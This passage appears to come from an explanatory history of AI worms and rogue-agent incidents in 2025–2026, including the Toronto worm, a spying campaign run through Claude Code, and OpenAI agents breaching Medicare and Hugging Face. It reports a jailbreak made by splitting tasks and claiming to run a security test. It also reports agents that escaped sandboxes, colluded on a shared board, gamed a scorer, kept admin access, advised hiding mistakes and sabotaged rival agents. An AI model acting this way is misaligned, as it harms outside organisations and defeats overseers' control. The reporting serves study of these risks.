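During the Toronto experiments, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after failing to attack a machine or copy itself, although the researchers had not asked it to improve itself. Because of these changes, they could not trust its logs, so they used separate programs to check which machines it had taken over. They also could not rely on safety measures inside a virtual machine, because an agent with administrator rights might change them.

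They therefore put every barrier outside the virtual machines, in the software that ran them and in the systems around it. One layer blocked traffic from leaving. Another imitated the internet by supplying stored copies of software packages an agent might try to download. This solved a problem like the one that had kept the MIT group from fully isolating its infected workstations in 1988. A third layer blocked other routes out of the laboratory's servers, and a fourth was a cryptographic check meant to stop the worm from accidentally running anywhere else. A separate program monitored the barriers and repaired them if their settings changed.

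Anthropic's copying test needed simpler attacks, but it also had to be contained, because a program that looks for open ports finds machines regardless of who owns them. The researchers ran the test on a network behind a firewall, with imitation devices. The 15 real television boxes were used in a different experiment, which tested only whether they could run a model together.

Zhou and Freeman named GLM-5.2 as a model that could complete the sequence, which lets other researchers repeat the comparison but also lets attackers know which free model to try. The Toronto paper does not name its model, and it omits parts of the harness and some of the tools that installed new copies. The Toronto team did not release the code and is working with the university on a way to vet researchers who ask for it. Before publication, the team consulted Canadian security and defence authorities and changed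 the paper considerably.

Withholding the harness probably does more good than withholding the model's name. Someone could try the open-weight models of 2025 that fit on one GPU until one worked, but would still have to build the software around it. But the secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results or find out how much of the worm's success came from the prepared tools.

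The team argued that keeping the findings secret would be unethical, since criminals and governments are probably doing similar work and defenders need time to prepare. If that is right, leaving out details can only delay an attacker, as Spafford thought about the code of the Morris worm. The older dispute over publishing viruses mostly concerned finished code and clear explanations. Here, much of the danger lies in engineering choices that took specialists many attempts to get right, so a paper can explain the principle and still omit much of the work.

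Guan and colleagues found that their institutions had no suitable procedures for this kind of research and had to create them. They want independent experts to review the containment of such experiments separately from the scientific results. They also want minimum standards for isolating, monitoring and shutting down worms.

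## AI agents in real attacks and unplanned break-ins, 2025–2026

The Toronto team and Anthropic told their worms to spread and supplied the machines to attack. In the real incidents of 2025 and 2026, people made far fewer of the decisions. Spies picked their victims but left most of the break-in to an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents working on tests or routine research had entered systems nobody had told them to access.

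### A spying campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

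People chose the targets, and agents then searched each target's systems, looked for flaws, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Claude would normally refuse such work, so the operators divided it into small steps that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security company with a legitimate test.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from finding a flaw to exploiting it. The percentage therefore measures labour and is weak evidence of who was in control. The agents also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check their results.

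Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to check it, and that the techniques were ordinary. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Tentler's objection has weakened, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company with nobody directing them. Anthropic's own statement is still the only evidence for the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

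No agent copied itself in this campaign. The agents obtained passwords and data for the spies, but the model ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could stop it by closing the accounts.

### Malware that queries a model while it runs

In November 2025, the same month as Anthropic's report, Google's threat-intelligence team reported on malware that contacts a language model during an attack. Ordinary malware carries all its instructions, so a defender who captures a copy can read them. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google linked to Russian military intelligence and found in use against Ukraine, instead sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model hosted online and ran the commands it returned, which collected documents and information about the computer. Its developers had written the requests in advance, so the model generated the commands but did not determine the goal or the victim.

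Another program, PROMPTFLUX, had Google's Gemini model rewrite its code to get past antivirus software. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, an old form of self-replication similar to Elk Cloner's. Google judged that it was still under development and could not yet break into a network.

Unlike the Toronto worm, both programs stop working properly if the company hosting the model cuts them off.

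### Research tasks that turned into break-ins

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password.

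The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

The delay in reporting the breach caused as much trouble as the breach itself. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, when it was searching through billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. The email went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

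This was one of 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two others from June. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In the other, an agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used the wallet to make a payment its task required. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

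In both cases the agent raised the question of permission in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. The agent with the wallet reasoned that anyone could have stolen the money, so it was "effectively abandoned". These agents had evidently learned that such actions might be wrong, but they treated the question as one more obstacle and found an argument for going ahead.

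### From a shared noticeboard to Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model website Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training tasks in May. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. But they could all install software from the same internal store of packages.

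On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not access. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in the store asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed messages and forbidden internet use in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but according to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline and repaired the flaws it had found, which also removed the messages. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

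The test behind the attack was ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some of these were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the way the task required.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, sent three people to investigate what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that an agent with an impossible task started a new message board on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

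Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have just submitted it. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag. Although OpenAI had not included this check, the agents put most of their effort into fooling it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, but this gained them nothing on the test.

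The agents used login details left exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, The Decoder reports. The company had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

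The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used someone's account on another service to store files. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. It said the attack had not affected its own customers' data.

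The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched their commands, while the models kept running at OpenAI. OpenAI describes no agent that copied its weights to another machine. Ending an agent's run did not remove the keys and code it had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code from earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

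### Joining in and holding back

One agent paused after recognising that its task did not allow it to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to block the transfer of private data.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that the group made individual agents behave worse, because agents reasoned that they should continue an attack their peers had started. It also cautions that the agents who joined may have been easier to persuade, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and most never used the board.

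### Other websites, and three break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's agents had also used public websites as noticeboards. Starting in mid-May, they made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site about programming. Fortune (2026) reported that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way round the deletions on a backup page. Researchers then found at least 12 more sites, including a teacher's chemistry site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares this activity to spam rather than hacking.

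OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before outside researchers published their findings in September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained that the case had seemed "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a weak reason for not disclosing it, because the wiki's owners had their own interest in knowing who was filling it with messages. OpenAI has since adopted a framework for publishing such incidents, but Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that it is voluntary.

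Anthropic had a similar problem in the summer of 2026. It said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Agents that stopped other agents

Core War programs attack each other by design. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a similar conflict among AI agents that were assigned to work on mathematics. The agents shared a workspace, and some stopped rival agents and tried to avoid being stopped themselves.

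Anthropic had also set up a conflict deliberately, in experiments published that month in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes one in which three groups of Claude agents shared a virtual machine, each with instructions to convert a system from Python into a different programming language. The groups began to attack one another for control of the workspace.

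This experiment shows that agents can become opponents without anyone mentioning an enemy. When another agent keeps changing the same files, it gets in the way of the task, and stopping it is an effective way to solve that problem. Because the agents' instructions were incompatible, the experiment cannot show how often agents would fight over ordinary work.

### Persistence or self-preservation?

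An agent that wanted to keep itself running could try to copy itself somewhere safe. None of the agents in these incidents is known to have done this, although several gained things they could have used for it:

| Incident | Who chose the target | What the agents gained | Did they copy themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | The spies | Passwords and data, for the spies | No |
| Medicare website | The agent | Unpublished data | No |
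| Cryptocurrency wallet | The agent | Money for one payment | No |
| Hugging Face | The agents | Passwords, accounts, storage and control of servers | None reported |
| Claude's test break-ins | No person | Access to three organisations | None reported |
| Rival agents | The agents | Fewer rivals in the workspace | None reported |

OpenAI blames the Hugging Face attack largely on its agents' persistence. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was behind most of the attack, and the agents most involved spent an unusually large amount of reasoning on their tasks. The first messages in May were also requests for help with blocked tasks.

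Training may also have rewarded cheating. OpenAI found that attempts to look for hidden files and test the limits of the sandbox had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that this could happen because cheating still earns a reward when the scoring program fails to detect it, which makes further cheating more likely.

Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes "sacrificial" agents that finished their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent whose main aim was to keep running would not do this, but some of the agents that took such risks believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

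Other evidence suggests that agents were doing more than persisting at a single task. Agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI removed it, and they created administrator accounts for later use. In a separate training run, a model left notes 27 times telling its future self to feel "no obligation to be subservient". In its notes, another model advised concealing mistakes. These actions preserved a communication channel, a means of access or an attitude, and could influence later agents even after the first had stopped.

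The two explanations are also closely related. In Omohundro's account of instrumental goals, self-preservation arises from persistence at a task, so an agent that avoids being stopped during a mathematics task may simply be trying to finish it. An agent that protected itself at the expense of its task would be clearer evidence of self-preservation as a separate aim, but none of the published cases shows this.

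On present evidence, persistence explains more of what happened than a drive to survive does, including why the agents kept attacking for days after they had the answer. But the servers at Hugging Face were just as compromised as they would have been if the agents had been trying to survive.

The evidence for motives is also limited because it comes mainly from chains of thought, which may not reveal everything that influenced an agent's choices. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the events in May and the later attack on its own network. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

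OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which should help if persistence is the main cause. It also found in a later test that the instructions and harness from the public version of ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The models had neither during the incident, because OpenAI wanted to measure what they could do without that protection. OpenAI also wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitor on the tests that led to the incident. It estimates that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

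### Investigations and new laws

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent might have affected three other government systems. The government has set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

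Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate AI developers under the EU's AI Act and fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. In September it was looking into the wiki case and had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

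Stanciuc wrote on 6 December, based on a Bloomberg report, that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU.

The AI Act exempts research, which creates a legal difficulty because both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the law extends that far. An exemption for research makes most sense when an unreleased model can affect only the people studying it, but OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had no part in it.

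American law has a different gap, because a prosecutor would have trouble finding a person who intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Even under the ruling against Robert Morris, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter other people's computers. OpenAI's test was supposed to stay in its sandbox, and no published account suggests that any employee wanted the agents to get into Hugging Face.
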